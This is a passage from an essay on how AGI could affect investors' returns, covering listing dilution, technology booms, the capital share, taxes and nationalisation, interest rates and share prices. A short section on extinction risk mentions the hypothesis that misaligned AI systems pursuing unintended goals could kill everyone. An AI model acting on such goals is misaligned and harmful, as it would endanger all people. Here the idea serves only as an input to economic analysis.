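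The market recovers when the new firms list. Jovanovic (2000) notes in *Technology and the Stock Market* that Microsoft sold shares to the public only in 1986. By 1996 the market was worth 132 percent of GDP, and companies that had been on the major exchanges in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise since 1981. An investor who held the whole market in 1968 and never added new companies therefore missed most of the recovery. Investors who bought each new company as it listed shared in the recovery, but only in the gains made after listing.

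Several facts fit this account. In 1973 and 1974, share prices fell most in the industries that used information technology most heavily. Small companies outperformed the large ones in the S&P 500 by a factor of nearly four from 1974 to 1982. Households also saved less, as they would if they expected to be richer later. Jovanovic doubts the usual explanation for the fall in share prices, the oil shock of 1973, because oil was a small part of most firms' costs and companies that used a lot of it did no worse than others.

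The argument still requires remarkable foresight from investors. *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2000) assumes that they anticipated the revolution by early 1973, when Intel had only just developed its second computer chip. It also assumes that established firms resisted the technology and that the threat of takeover did not force them to change until the mid-1980s. The 1970s also brought high inflation and a deep recession, and stock prices would have fallen if investors had simply demanded higher returns. The theory is more convincing as a description of what can happen to established firms than as the main explanation for that crash.

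With AGI, shareholders' returns would depend heavily on whether today's largest listed companies turned out to be the incumbents or the newcomers. Many of them are building AI, whereas the largest companies of 1972 were mostly buyers of computers.

### Why technology shares rise and then fall

Shares in companies with a revolutionary technology often soar and then crash. Pástor and Veronesi (2009) show in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* that this can happen even if investors are perfectly rational.

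In their model, nobody knows at first whether the new technology will raise or lower average productivity. A few small firms try it, and the rest of the economy adopts it only if the results are good enough. Until then, a failure would hurt only the small firms. Investors can easily spread that risk across many holdings, so they demand little extra return for it and pay high prices for the firms' shares.

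Good results raise the profits that investors expect, which pushes prices up further. But they also make it more likely that the whole economy will come to depend on the technology. If it then disappointed, everyone would be poorer at once, and diversification would not help. Investors demand a higher return for bearing this risk, which lowers prices today. The effect of higher expected profits is stronger at first, but the effect of risk later outweighs it. In a simulated revolution lasting six years, the value of the new firms rises about fivefold and then halves. The rest of the market also rises and then falls, but by much less.

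Investors in the model cannot profit from knowing this pattern, because it appears only when the technology succeeds, and they do not know in advance whether it will. Across all 50,000 simulations, including those where the technology fails, investors on average earn exactly the return they expected. The rise and fall are larger when the technology is more uncertain or adoption is faster, and AGI could well be an extreme case of both.

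The internet boom fits the model closely. The NASDAQ index, which contains many technology companies, quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and had fallen back to its 1996 level by October 2002. Between 1997 and 2002 its beta, the percentage it typically moved when the rest of the market moved by 1 percent, doubled from 1 to 2, as the model predicts if a technology's risk is spreading to the whole economy. Much of the productivity gain came after shareholders had taken their losses. Productivity growth, measured as a three-year average, rose from about 1 percent a year in 2002 to 2.5 percent in 2004 and 2005.

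Pástor and Veronesi find a similar pattern in early American railways. The network more than tripled in length during the 1850s and crossed the Mississippi. Railway shares became more sensitive to the rest of the market and fell further than other shares in the years up to 1857.

Neither episode proves that investors were rational. A financial panic struck in 1857, and the fall in technology shares after 2000 overlapped with a recession. Overenthusiasm would also make prices rise and then collapse, though it would explain the rise in beta less clearly. Whether or not investors were rational, a broad portfolio can lose value while a technological revolution is succeeding.

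### What railway and internet investors earned

Canals were the new transport technology before railways replaced them. British canal shares rose by 140 percent between 1816 and 1824. The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825, and canal shares lost more than 70 percent of their value over the next 25 years, according to the Credit Suisse yearbook.

British railway shares more than doubled in 1835, then fell back almost to where they had started. They more than doubled again by 1845, then lost two thirds of their value by 1849. Over about 25 years, investors still had a capital gain of 3 percent a year, plus dividends. That was a reasonable return, but somebody who bought in 1845 did much worse than somebody who bought in 1830.

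People who invested in American railways much later did well. TEBI's *AI and stock returns*, an article on an investment website, reports that a dollar in US railway shares at the start of 1900 grew to $62,716 by the end of 2014, compared with $39,134 for the whole market. With dividends reinvested and before adjusting for inflation, those are returns of 10.1 and 9.6 percent a year. Over the same period, railways shrank from 63 percent of the US market's value to less than 1 percent. An industry can shrink to a tiny share of the market and still earn its shareholders good returns if its shares are cheap enough at the start and it pays out its profits instead of trying to grow.

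US technology shares rose ninefold in the five years to March 2000 and then fell by 82 percent, so they had to rise more than fivefold to regain their peak. Although the internet changed a large part of the economy, technology shares returned 10.5 percent a year from 1995 to 2014, only slightly more than the US market's 9.9 percent. These averages depend on the starting date, and an investor who invested steadily through the boom would have bought many shares at high prices.

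### How few companies produce the gains

New companies matter more to a diversified investor than the average return on any one industry. Jovanovic estimates that companies that joined the US market in the 1920s, when electricity and cars were spreading, were together worth nearly $1.5 trillion by 1998. That was more than the entrants from any other decade before the 1960s, even though the 1920s companies had to survive the Depression.

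Older companies' share of the stock market's value shrank as newer ones listed. For firms that had listed before 1935, it shrank by 2.2 percent a year until the early 1970s, close to Bernstein and Arnott's estimate of dilution, and by 3.4 percent a year after 1974, as computers spread. An unchanged portfolio of old companies would lose half its share of the market in 31 years at the slower rate and in 20 years at the faster one. This supports the idea that a technological wave speeds up dilution, but the evidence comes from only one wave.

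The gains also came from a small share of companies. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018), Hendrik Bessembinder studied almost 26,000 US stocks from 1926 to 2016. More than half of them returned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt. The best 4 percent of companies accounted for everything shareholders gained beyond the return on that debt, while the other 96 percent together only matched that return.

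This concentration of gains in a few companies is a strong argument for holding the whole market. An investor who picks 20 companies at random has a good chance of missing most of the big winners, while an index fund owns every one of them once it has listed and joined the index. But if a handful of AI companies produced most of the wealth from AGI and stayed private until they were already enormous, the fund would miss their early growth while owning all the losers from the beginning.

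## How much of the extra income would reach shareholders?

When a machine takes over a job, the pay for that job goes to whoever owns the machine. AGI could do this across most of the economy, moving a large part of national income from workers to owners. This is the best reason to expect a broad portfolio to outgrow GDP. But much of the income would go toward paying for the new machines, and other owners, customers and governments would take part of the rest.

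### How much capital income could rise

In the extreme scenario of the Anthropic Institute's model, Korinek and colleagues put GDP in 2030 at 32.4 percent above its path without AI, and the capital share at 54.8 percent instead of 40:

**1.324 × 54.8 ÷ 40 = 1.81**

Capital income is therefore 81 percent higher than it would have been, while labour income hardly changes. In the substantial scenario, capital income rises by 19 percent and the labour share drops by four percentage points in four years. The US labour share fell by only slightly more than that in the four decades after 1980.

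Owners can do well even without spectacular advances in AI. Korinek and colleagues also model a case that combines the substantial scenario's technology with scarce capital, few jobs in which AI only assists people, and no new tasks for humans. In this case, GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Owners therefore gain 11.5 percent of GDP, which is more than the whole increase in output.

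The US labour share reached a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. This figure is not comparable with the model's 60 percent because definitions of the labour share vary between series. The share was falling long before AI could do much office work.

### Why owners of existing machines gain less

In the extreme scenario, capital income is 81 percent higher, but there is also 56 percent more capital. The return per unit of capital, after depreciation, rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent a year. Someone who owned the same machines throughout would earn 28 percent more, and the rest of the gain would go to the people who paid for the new machines.

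The split of the extra income between labour and capital depends on how readily investors supply more capital. Korinek and colleagues measure this with an elasticity, the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the rental price of capital rises by 1 percent. Their main estimate is 3, but they also try other values. The table below compares 2030 in the extreme scenario with 2030 without AI. Its capital income column is derived from their figures for GDP and labour share.

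| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP | Average wage | Capital stock | Total capital income | Net return (6.5% without AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +21% | −9% | +34% | +78% | 10.3% |
| 3 | +32% | +10% | +56% | +81% | 8.3% |
| 6 | +37% | +18% | +67% | +82% | 7.5% |
| Unlimited | +43% | +30% | +82% | +82% | 6.5% |

Total capital income rises by about 80 percent in every case. But the owner of an existing machine earns 58 percent more if capital is scarce and nothing extra if it is unlimited.

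This happens because machines still need workers. A high return attracts investment, each worker gets more machines, and each additional machine adds less output than the one before. Investors keep building until the return falls back to normal. By then workers are the scarce input, and firms bid up their wages. The labour share still falls, to 49 percent, because the economy uses so much more capital. A falling labour share is therefore poor evidence that shareholders earn more per dollar invested.

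Capital would probably be scarce for quite a while in a real boom. The capital stock in the model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so expanding it by 56 percent means adding nearly two years' worth of GDP in less than four years. That is on top of the quarter of GDP that the economy without AI invests every year. Even the scarce-capital case requires extra capital worth more than a year of GDP. Finding the savings for this would be hard, even with a lot of foreign money, so growth this fast would probably push the return well above 8.3 percent. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not link faster growth to the return savers demand, and that adding this link could raise the return substantially.

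A fund holding all listed firms would benefit from the shortage because those firms already own machines. Once investment caught up, the fund would earn an ordinary return on more capital.

### If machines no longer need workers

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel point out that tools such as hammers lose value when there are too few people to use them. This has limited the fortunes of people who accumulate capital. Full automation would remove the limit, because machines would do the work that now requires people.

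In the AK model, each unit of capital produces A a year no matter how many units there are, so the return after depreciation, d, is A − d. If capital is worth three years' output, A is one third, and depreciation of 5 percent leaves a return of 28 percent a year. With a saving rate of 25 percent, the economy grows only 3.3 percent a year. Owners are spending most of their income, and the wealth of one who reinvested everything would grow much faster than everyone else's.

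The return on capital could be much lower if the machines were expensive. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which firms start building costly robots only when wages have risen far enough. Their equations imply that the return on capital doesn't change when firms start building robots, and that it stays the same however many they build, while the labour share falls towards zero.

Land would partly restore the old limit on the return on capital. If landowners received 5 percent of income, owners of capital would receive about 95 percent, but the return on capital would eventually settle at a level that depends on how patient savers are. If land or minerals proved hard to replace, their owners would end up with nearly all income.

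Full automation is much better for the fund than the case where workers are still needed, because the high return lasts even as investors build more machines. Existing machines still wouldn't become much more valuable than new ones, because anybody could order a new one at cost. Shareholders would get rich by earning a high return for many years rather than through an immediate jump in the value of what they own.

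### From capital income to listed profits

A large part of capital income goes to replacing capital that wears out. At the model's depreciation rate of 5 percent, replacement takes about 17 of the 40 percentage points of GDP that owners receive today. Chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings. A $100 chip that lasts four years has to earn about $33 a year to give its owner a return of 8.3 percent, and $25 of that goes toward replacing the chip.

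Homeowners, landlords, lenders and the owners of private companies also receive part of the capital income left after worn-out assets are replaced, so listed firms' profits are much smaller than the capital share.

AI would increase the income of whoever controls the scarcest input. While chips are scarce, those are mostly chip designers and manufacturers, and a broad fund owns shares in the large listed ones. If electricity became the bottleneck, more of the income would go to power producers and owners of land with a good grid connection, many of which are not listed. A fund of all listed firms would receive some of these gains in either case, but not all of them.

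Shareholders gain more than lenders at first, because interest on existing loans is fixed. A firm with $100 of capital, $40 of it borrowed at 5 percent, pays $2 a year in interest. If its return on capital rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent, its shareholders' income rises 40 percent, from $4.50 to $6.30, compared with 28 percent if the firm had no debt. This advantage lasts until the firm has to renew its loans at higher rates.

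### Normal returns and monopoly profits

If investors require a return of 6.5 percent, machines that earn a firm $6.50 a year are worth $100. If the firm paid $100 for them, its existing shareholders are no richer. They would be richer if the firm could also earn an extra $6.50 a year by charging more for something rivals cannot copy. That extra income is monopoly profit, and if it lasted, it would be worth another $100 without any further investment.

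Existing shareholders can therefore gain more than the normal return if they already own capital that becomes scarce or own firms with monopoly profits. The Anthropic Institute's model includes almost no monopoly profits. It assumes perfectly competitive final goods markets, and the small profit that firms make while wages adjust never exceeds half a percent of GDP. If AI strengthened monopolies, the model's 81 percent figure could be too low for shareholders.

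The 97 percent yearly price declines that Korinek and McKelvey measured show strong competition at any given level of capability. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to this competition because customers satisfied with older performance need to pay little more than the cost of computing. A developer can charge a premium mainly for abilities that its rivals do not yet have.

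The value of that lead depends heavily on how long it lasts. A profit of $10 billion a year is worth about $70 billion today if it lasts ten years and investors discount it at 7 percent. If rivals catch up after one year, it is worth less than $10 billion, which may not cover the cost of developing the model.

Prices have fallen, but so have costs, so margins are not necessarily thin. Figures from Bank of Italy researchers imply that renting out a $4.5 million rack of chips could repay its purchase price in five to eight months, before electricity and other running costs. If the rack lasted four years, rent of $1.5 million a year plus running costs would be enough to recover the purchase price and earn an 8.3 percent return. Rents could fall by around three quarters if supply caught up with demand. The present margin points more to a shortage than to a lasting monopoly.

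If AI raised GDP by 32 percent and its owners kept 3 percent of the gain as monopoly profit, in line with William Nordhaus's estimate for past technologies, they would receive about 1 percent of GDP. Corporate profits would then rise by about a tenth if they started at 10 percent of GDP, or by about 65 percent if AI's owners kept a fifth of the gain instead.

AI's owners might profit more from it than the owners of earlier inventions did from theirs. A company whose AI sped up its own research could widen its lead instead of losing it, and customers might pay a great deal for the best available system. But most listed companies would be buyers of AI. It would cut their competitors' costs as well as their own, so those without a protected market would probably have to pass the savings on to customers.

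### What governments could take

Even a large increase in ordinary taxes would leave shareholders with much of an 81 percent gain. The US federal tax rate on corporate profits is 21 percent. Raising it to 35 percent would cut after-tax profit by 18 percent, from 79 cents of each dollar to 65.

Governments would have a strong reason to raise taxes on capital, because many of them tax labour more heavily. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) studies the European Union and finds that automation can raise output by 12 percent and still make public services harder to pay for. If foreigners own the new machines, the income escapes the local consumption tax, and it also escapes the capital tax if the country taxes only its own residents. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that even limited automation should make capital taxes more important relative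 to labour taxes.

If workers are still needed and capital can move freely, workers bear a capital tax through lower wages, because investors build fewer machines until their after-tax return is back to normal. A tax on monopoly profit falls on shareholders, because they can't earn more by using the monopoly differently. Under full automation, owners would pay a capital tax, because there would be hardly any wages left to fall.

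Trammell and Patel call a global progressive capital tax "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality in that world. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates this claim from the claim that labour's share will go to zero, and says the tax claim depends partly on international coordination and on who actually pays taxes. Without coordination, a country that taxed its machines heavily might end up with fewer of them.

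*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviews more specific proposals, including taxes on computing power and on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. It also covers windfall clauses, in which a company promises in advance to give away part of any enormous profit. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish cited such promises, including OpenAI's cap on investors' profits, as one reason AI companies might not earn high profits for shareholders. OpenAI has since dropped the cap, which suggests that companies may abandon voluntary limits once they expect to exceed them.

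Chow and colleagues also thought it "extremely plausible" that a state would try to nationalize a private company that had developed truly transformative AI. By the summer of 2026, partial public ownership had become a serious proposal in Washington. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on AI companies, payable in shares. Fortune (2026) reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a release from his office, estimates that a 5 percent annual dividend from the fund would pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

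OpenAI has suggested something much smaller, and was in early talks about giving the US government a 5 percent stake, according to *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026). Sam Altman wanted other leading AI companies to do the same, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). In June, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that President Trump had already spoken warmly of making the public a partner in AI companies.

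These plans would cost a diversified investor less than they might appear to. The table assumes that the affected AI companies make up a fifth of a fund's value, that they receive no compensation and that firms cannot pass a tax on.

| Measure | Loss to shareholders of the AI companies | Loss to the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Government receives 5% of AI companies | 5% | 1% |
| Government receives 50% of AI companies | 50% | 10% |
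| Government takes over AI companies completely | 100% | 20% |
| Tax on all companies' profits rises from 21% to 35% | 18% | 18% |

An ordinary tax increase on all companies would cost the fund more than the Sanders plan, and nearly as much as fully nationalizing the AI companies. An American with a modest portfolio might gain from the Sanders plan. At a 5 percent payout, $1,000 a year is worth about $20,000, and somebody with less than $200,000 in the fund would lose less than that. This assumes that the payments last. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, so the public fund might have to sell shares to make the payments.

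A small government stake seems fairly likely, because the largest potential donor and the president have both shown interest. A 50 percent stake would need Congress to approve one of the largest transfers of property in American history. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would gain control of the companies and an incentive to make sure they never failed. That is a good argument against the policy, but protection from failure could be worth a lot to the remaining shareholders. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies are too different from the industries that usually finance sovereign wealth funds, such as Norway's. If AGI put a large part of the workforce out of work, though, voters might accept measures that look extreme today.

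### Would mass job losses destroy profits?

Firms that replace their workers may also lose customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes this argument with a model in which every firm has a reason to automate too much.

Suppose AI can do a $50,000 job for $20,000, saving the firm $30,000. The former worker spends $40,000 a year less, but if that loss is spread evenly over 100 firms, the firm that cut the job loses only $400 of sales, so it automates. If all 100 firms do the same, each loses $40,000 of sales for every job it cuts, which is more than the $30,000 it saves. Taxing profits does not change the decision in this model, because the tax reduces the profit from either choice by the same proportion. A charge on each automated task would change the decision.

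But the firm's owners now have $30,000 of the worker's $50,000, and the AI supplier has the other $20,000. Total demand falls only if they spend less of it than the worker did, counting purchases of machines as spending. Rich people save a larger share of their income, but their savings can pay other firms to build data centres, factories and power stations.

The national accounts make this more precise. If workers spend everything they earn, and leaving foreign trade aside, then

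**capital income after tax = owners' consumption + investment + government deficit**

The economist Michał Kalecki argued in the 1930s that owners as a group can earn high profits while wages fall, provided that they keep consuming and investing or the government borrows to support spending. A single firm cannot maintain total spending by itself, so falling wages can still reduce total profits.

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI, so they could buy about as much. Owners, investing firms and governments would have to buy the extra output. While the large amount of capital required is being built, a shortage of savings seems more likely than a shortage of buyers.

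The danger is greater if investors lose confidence after the layoffs. Spending on data centres would stop, displaced workers would have little income, and owners might save instead of consuming. Profits could then fall very quickly even though the technology worked. Korinek and colleagues leave this possibility out of their model, so their figures for capital income provide no evidence against it.

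Governments could make such a collapse less likely by supporting people who lose their jobs. Korinek and colleagues calculate that cognitive workers would be as well off as without AI if they received payments worth about 9 percent of GDP, similar to what the US spends on Social Security and Medicare. If capital owners paid the whole amount and production did not change, their income would still be about 50 percent higher than without AI. Recipients would also spend part of the money at listed companies, particularly those that sell everyday goods.

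## Would share prices rise or fall once investors expected faster growth?

If investors began to expect an AGI boom, larger expected profits would immediately push share prices up, while higher interest rates would push them down. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on how willing people are to postpone consumption, and economists disagree about that.

### The price of a growing dividend

A share is worth the sum of its future dividends, each marked down for the wait. Suppose it pays D next year, the dividend grows at a rate g every year after that, and investors discount the future at a rate r:

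**P = D/(1+r) + D(1+g)/(1+r)² + D(1+g)²/(1+r)³ + …**

Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1+g)/(1+r). As long as r is greater than g, the terms shrink and add up to

**P = D ÷ (r − g)**

If investors expected faster growth, the discount rate would probably change as well. With a discount rate of 8 percent and growth of 2 percent, the price is 16.7 times the dividend. If growth rose to 6 percent and the discount rate stayed at 8 percent, that ratio would triple to 50. People who assume that AGI would be wonderful for shares have roughly this increase in mind.

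### Why expected growth raises interest rates

People who expect their incomes to double in a few years would like to spend some of that money now, by borrowing or saving less. This is easy for one person but much harder for a whole country, because every borrower needs a lender and the lenders expect to be richer too. Interest rates therefore rise until people are willing to wait to spend.

The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, written ψ, measures how readily higher rates persuade them. When the interest rate rises by one percentage point, people choose a plan in which their consumption grows ψ points faster. If ρ is their impatience, the interest rate at which they would keep consumption flat, then g = ψ × (r − ρ). Rearranging gives what economists call the Ramsey rule:

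**r = ρ + g ÷ ψ**

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies the rule with ψ at 1 and ρ at 1 percent. If consumption per person grows 1 percent a year, the real interest rate is 2 percent, not far from the level in rich countries. With explosive growth of 30 percent a year, the rate is 31 percent.

Putting the Ramsey rule into the price formula, for dividends that grow as fast as consumption, gives

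**P ÷ D = 1 ÷ (ρ + g × (1/ψ − 1))**

Faster growth lowers the price if ψ is below one, because it makes the denominator larger, and raises the price if ψ is above one. If ψ is exactly one, growth drops out of the formula.

The next table shows the effect of a permanent rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. It uses a ρ of 4 percent, which is high for impatience alone but also covers the extra return investors want for holding shares.

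| ψ | Price-dividend ratio before | Ratio after | Change in price at once | Yearly return before | Yearly return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 7.1 | −57% | 8% | 24% |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | None | 6% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 30 | 150 | +400% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

The same good news about the economy could cut share prices by more than half or multiply them by five.

### The loss at once and the return afterwards

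The last column matters as much as the change in price. In the top row, an investor with $100 in shares has $43 on the day after the news. But those shares now return 24 percent a year, so an investor who reinvests the dividends is back to $100 in about four years. After a little over six years, the investor has $160, which is what the shares would have been worth by then without the news.

It also matters whether somebody already owned shares or bought them afterwards. These are the results after ten years, with all dividends reinvested:

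| ψ | $100 held since before the news | $100 invested just after it | $100 if growth had stayed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $368 | $859 | $216 |
| 1 | $371 | $371 | $179 |
| 1.5 | $1,378 | $276 | $168 |

In all three cases, existing shareholders end up better off than they would without the boom, even after the crash. Young people with most of their saving ahead of them do best if the price falls. If it jumps, they pay 150 times the yearly dividend and then earn barely more than the economy's growth rate.

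After ten years, the economy is 2.6 times as large, and the holdings of investors who reinvest their dividends have grown even more. The holdings of investors who spend their dividends outgrow the economy only in the bottom row, where the price jumps at the start. In the top row, their shares are worth $111 after ten years. Their dividends have kept up with the economy, though, so the crash barely affects a retiree who lives on dividends alone. It does hurt a retiree who has to sell shares in the first few years. It also hurts anyone who bought $100 of shares with $60 of borrowed money, because the shares are suddenly worth less than the loan.

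Long-term bondholders would do worse than shareholders in every row, because bond payments do not grow with the economy. An inflation-protected bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose 98 percent of its value if ψ were 0.5 and 77 percent if ψ were 1.5.

### Booms that end, and profits that others share

The ratio of 150 shouldn't be taken literally. More than half of that price comes from dividends due over a century from now, which no investor can count on. If permanent growth reached 12 percent, which investors can't count on either, the formula would give an infinite price.

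Suppose, more realistically, that growth of 10 percent lasts for 20 years and then returns to 2 percent. With ψ at 1.5, the price-dividend ratio rises from 30 to about 44, a gain of 46 percent instead of the 400 percent under permanent 10 percent growth. With ψ at 0.5, the ratio falls from 16.7 to about 8, nearly as far as under permanent growth, because at a discount rate of 24 percent investors already gave little weight to dividends beyond the first 20 years.

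Dilution has a similar effect. Suppose new shares and new firms keep dividends per share growing 2 percentage points slower than the economy, both before and after the news. A permanent boom then halves the ratio when ψ is 0.5 and doubles it when ψ is 1.5.

A rise in the profit share would help shareholders. To cancel the 57 percent fall, dividends would have to rise immediately to 2.3 times their current level, and then also grow faster. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the owner of an existing machine earns only 28 percent more by 2030. Lasting monopoly profits could make up the difference for some firms, but making it up for the whole market would take a lot of such profits.

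### What is known about ψ

Chow and colleagues report that economists usually set ψ between about 0.2 and 2. Papers on the wider economy tend to use values below one, while papers on asset prices tend to use values above one, so the two literatures imply opposite effects of growth on the stock market.

One of the lowest estimates, 0.1, comes from Michael Best and colleagues, who studied mortgages. Lenders charge a higher interest rate once a loan passes certain thresholds, and the number of people who borrow just under a threshold shows how far they will rearrange their spending to get a better rate. But in the Ramsey rule, even with ρ at only 1 percent, this value implies that growth of 2 percent would require a real interest rate of 21 percent, far above the rate in any rich country. People with mortgages may also behave differently from the investors who set share prices.

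Chow and colleagues' own evidence comes from comparing countries. They collected ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries from surveys of professional forecasters, and looked at how ten-year real interest rates changed when the growth forecasts did. For 14 countries they measured real rates using the yields on inflation-linked bonds, which show the real rate directly. For the larger group they subtracted forecast inflation from the yields on ordinary government bonds. In both cases they also tried to remove the part of the yield that compensates lenders for the risk of default.

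Using forecasts improves on much of the earlier work, which inferred expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023, that method would have put expected US inflation at about 3.7 percent, when professional forecasters expected 2.7 percent. Long-term rates are also the right ones to use, because central banks raise short-term rates to slow the economy. High short-term rates then coincide with low growth, which can hide a link between high rates and high growth over longer periods.

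In these data, a one-point rise in expected growth went with a rise in real rates of between 0.2 and 1 point, averaging 0.53. In the simple model this ratio equals 1 ÷ ψ, so the average implies a ψ of about 1.9, at which faster growth raises share prices. Chow and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and they warn against relying on any specific estimate.

There are good reasons for the warning. Survey forecasts are an imperfect measure of what investors expect, and these errors make interest rates look less responsive than they are, which biases the estimate of ψ upward. The data also contain nothing resembling AGI. To avoid outliers, Chow and colleagues excluded every case in which forecast growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, whereas the boom in the tables is a change of eight points. Changes in expected growth also explained only 1 to 10 percent of the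 variation in changes in real rates.

Many things besides expectations about AI move real rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite one Federal Reserve governor who warned that large US deficits would push up the natural rate of interest (roughly, the real rate at which the economy is in balance) and another who argued that tariffs were pushing it down. So a saver can't easily tell from a rise in rates whether investors have changed their minds about AI.

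According to a December 2024 abstract reposted in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher long-term interest rates. The latest version of the work dates from June 2026. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) describe the work's result only as a positive correlation between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth. They note that several earlier studies, using short-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or negative relation.

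There is fairly good evidence that faster expected growth raises real interest rates, but it does not show whether ψ is above or below one. A value close to one, which implies little immediate change in share prices and higher returns afterwards, is at least as defensible as the values that imply a crash or a fivefold gain.

### When growth might not raise rates

Under the Ramsey rule, faster growth raises interest rates because people get less out of an extra dollar as they become richer. If AGI made people richer without making an extra dollar less useful to them, they would have no reason to save less, and rates would not rise.

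Chow and colleagues discuss two ways this could happen. People might care only about how much they have compared with others, so a boom that lifted everyone equally would not make anybody feel rich. Or AGI might produce new goods so desirable that people still wanted more money however much they had. For example, people would have good reason to keep saving for a treatment that added 20 healthy years to their lives. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that "economic growth" is not really a single thing.

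Both exceptions would be good for share prices. If dividends grow at 6 percent and the discount rate stays at 8 percent, the price triples, as in the first example. Neither exception is likely to hold completely, since most people do care about their own standard of living and AGI would also make many existing goods cheaper. But either could make rates rise less.

Consumers might also fail to see the boom coming. Even then, rates would rise if investors in financial markets saw it, according to Chow and colleagues.

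### A small chance of a boom

So far investors have been certain about the future. In practice they would have to weigh a boom against the possibility that nothing much happens, and uncertainty tends to lower interest rates because people save more as a precaution. If yearly consumption growth varies around its average with a variance Var, the rule becomes

**r = ρ + g ÷ ψ − Var ÷ (2ψ²)**

The last term is usually small. With ψ at 0.5, an increase in growth from 2 to 10 percent raises the interest rate by 16 percentage points. Uncertainty would cancel that rise only if annual growth typically differed from its average by 28 percentage points.

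Uncertainty about whether the boom will happen at all matters much more. Take Chow and colleagues' values for ψ and ρ, with which growth of 2 percent gives a rate of 3 percent and growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. A bond's price is the average of its values in the two futures, weighted by their probabilities. This is the yield on a bond that makes one payment in 30 years:

| Chance that growth rises to 10% at once | Yield on a 30-year bond |
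|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| Certain | 11.0% |

Even odds of a boom raise the yield to only about 5 percent, below the 7 percent midpoint between 3 and 11, because the bond is worth very little in a boom and nearly all its value comes from the future without one. For the same reason, a larger boom hardly changes the yield. With a 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth, it would be 3.4 percent. Low long-term rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't regard an early boom as nearly certain, but weak evidence that they have ruled it out.

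Share prices reflect an average over the possible futures in the same way. A 10 percent chance of the 20-year boom would lower them by about 5 percent if ψ were 0.5 and raise them by about 5 percent if ψ were 1.5. Most of the price change would come later, as investors became convinced that the boom would happen.

### The risk of extinction

Chow and colleagues also consider the possibility that AI kills everyone. Some AI researchers think this could happen if very capable systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals people did not intend. People have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see, so a higher risk of extinction reduces saving and raises real interest rates. In the formulas, a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction has the same effect as an extra 2 percentage points of impatience.

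Growth and extinction therefore affect interest rates in the same direction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this the main point of an online post that preceded the paper. They observed in early 2023 that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or financial markets were badly underestimating it.

Unlike faster growth, extinction risk raises the discount rate without raising dividends, so it always lowers share prices. With ψ at 1, a yearly risk of 2 percent reduces the price-dividend ratio from 25 to 16.7. With ψ at 1.5, the same risk reduces the gain from a permanent boom from fivefold to 25 percent. Shareholders who bought at the lower price would earn an extra 2 percent a year for as long as the world survived.

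Andrews and Farboodi show that, in their pricing model, the prospect of unlimited plenty affects today's prices in the same way as the prospect of extinction, because investors would have no use for a payment if they were dead or already had everything they wanted. A rise in long-term interest rates could therefore mean that investors think either outcome has become more likely.

Some direct evidence suggests that people who expect to live longer save more. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy and led families to save more and spend more on education. In another Malawian study, people who learned that they had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in crops and livestock. People who find out early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less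 likely to finish college.

These studies concern individuals, who can adjust their plans while everyone else carries on as usual. There is much less evidence on threats to everybody. Chow and colleagues review studies of saving and the fear of nuclear war, but report correlations in both directions. It is also unclear whose trades would make market prices reflect the risk. In a comment on an earlier essay by Chow and colleagues, a reader argued that professional traders are rewarded for picking better investments, not for working out whether their clients should stop saving because the world may end.

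Fear of a disaster that people would survive raises the price of safe bonds and lowers their yield, because investors want assets that would still pay out afterwards. Fear of extinction gives them no such reason to prefer bonds, since bonds and shares would be equally worthless.

### Why share prices are a poor guide to what investors expect

The reader was commenting on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, which argues that it is futile to infer from share prices when investors expect transformative AI. The most important reason, in their view, is that extinction would make AI companies worthless however capable their products were. AI companies might also fail to keep their profits because of voluntary caps or nationalization, the companies that succeed might not be listed, and higher interest rates might cancel the effect of higher profits.

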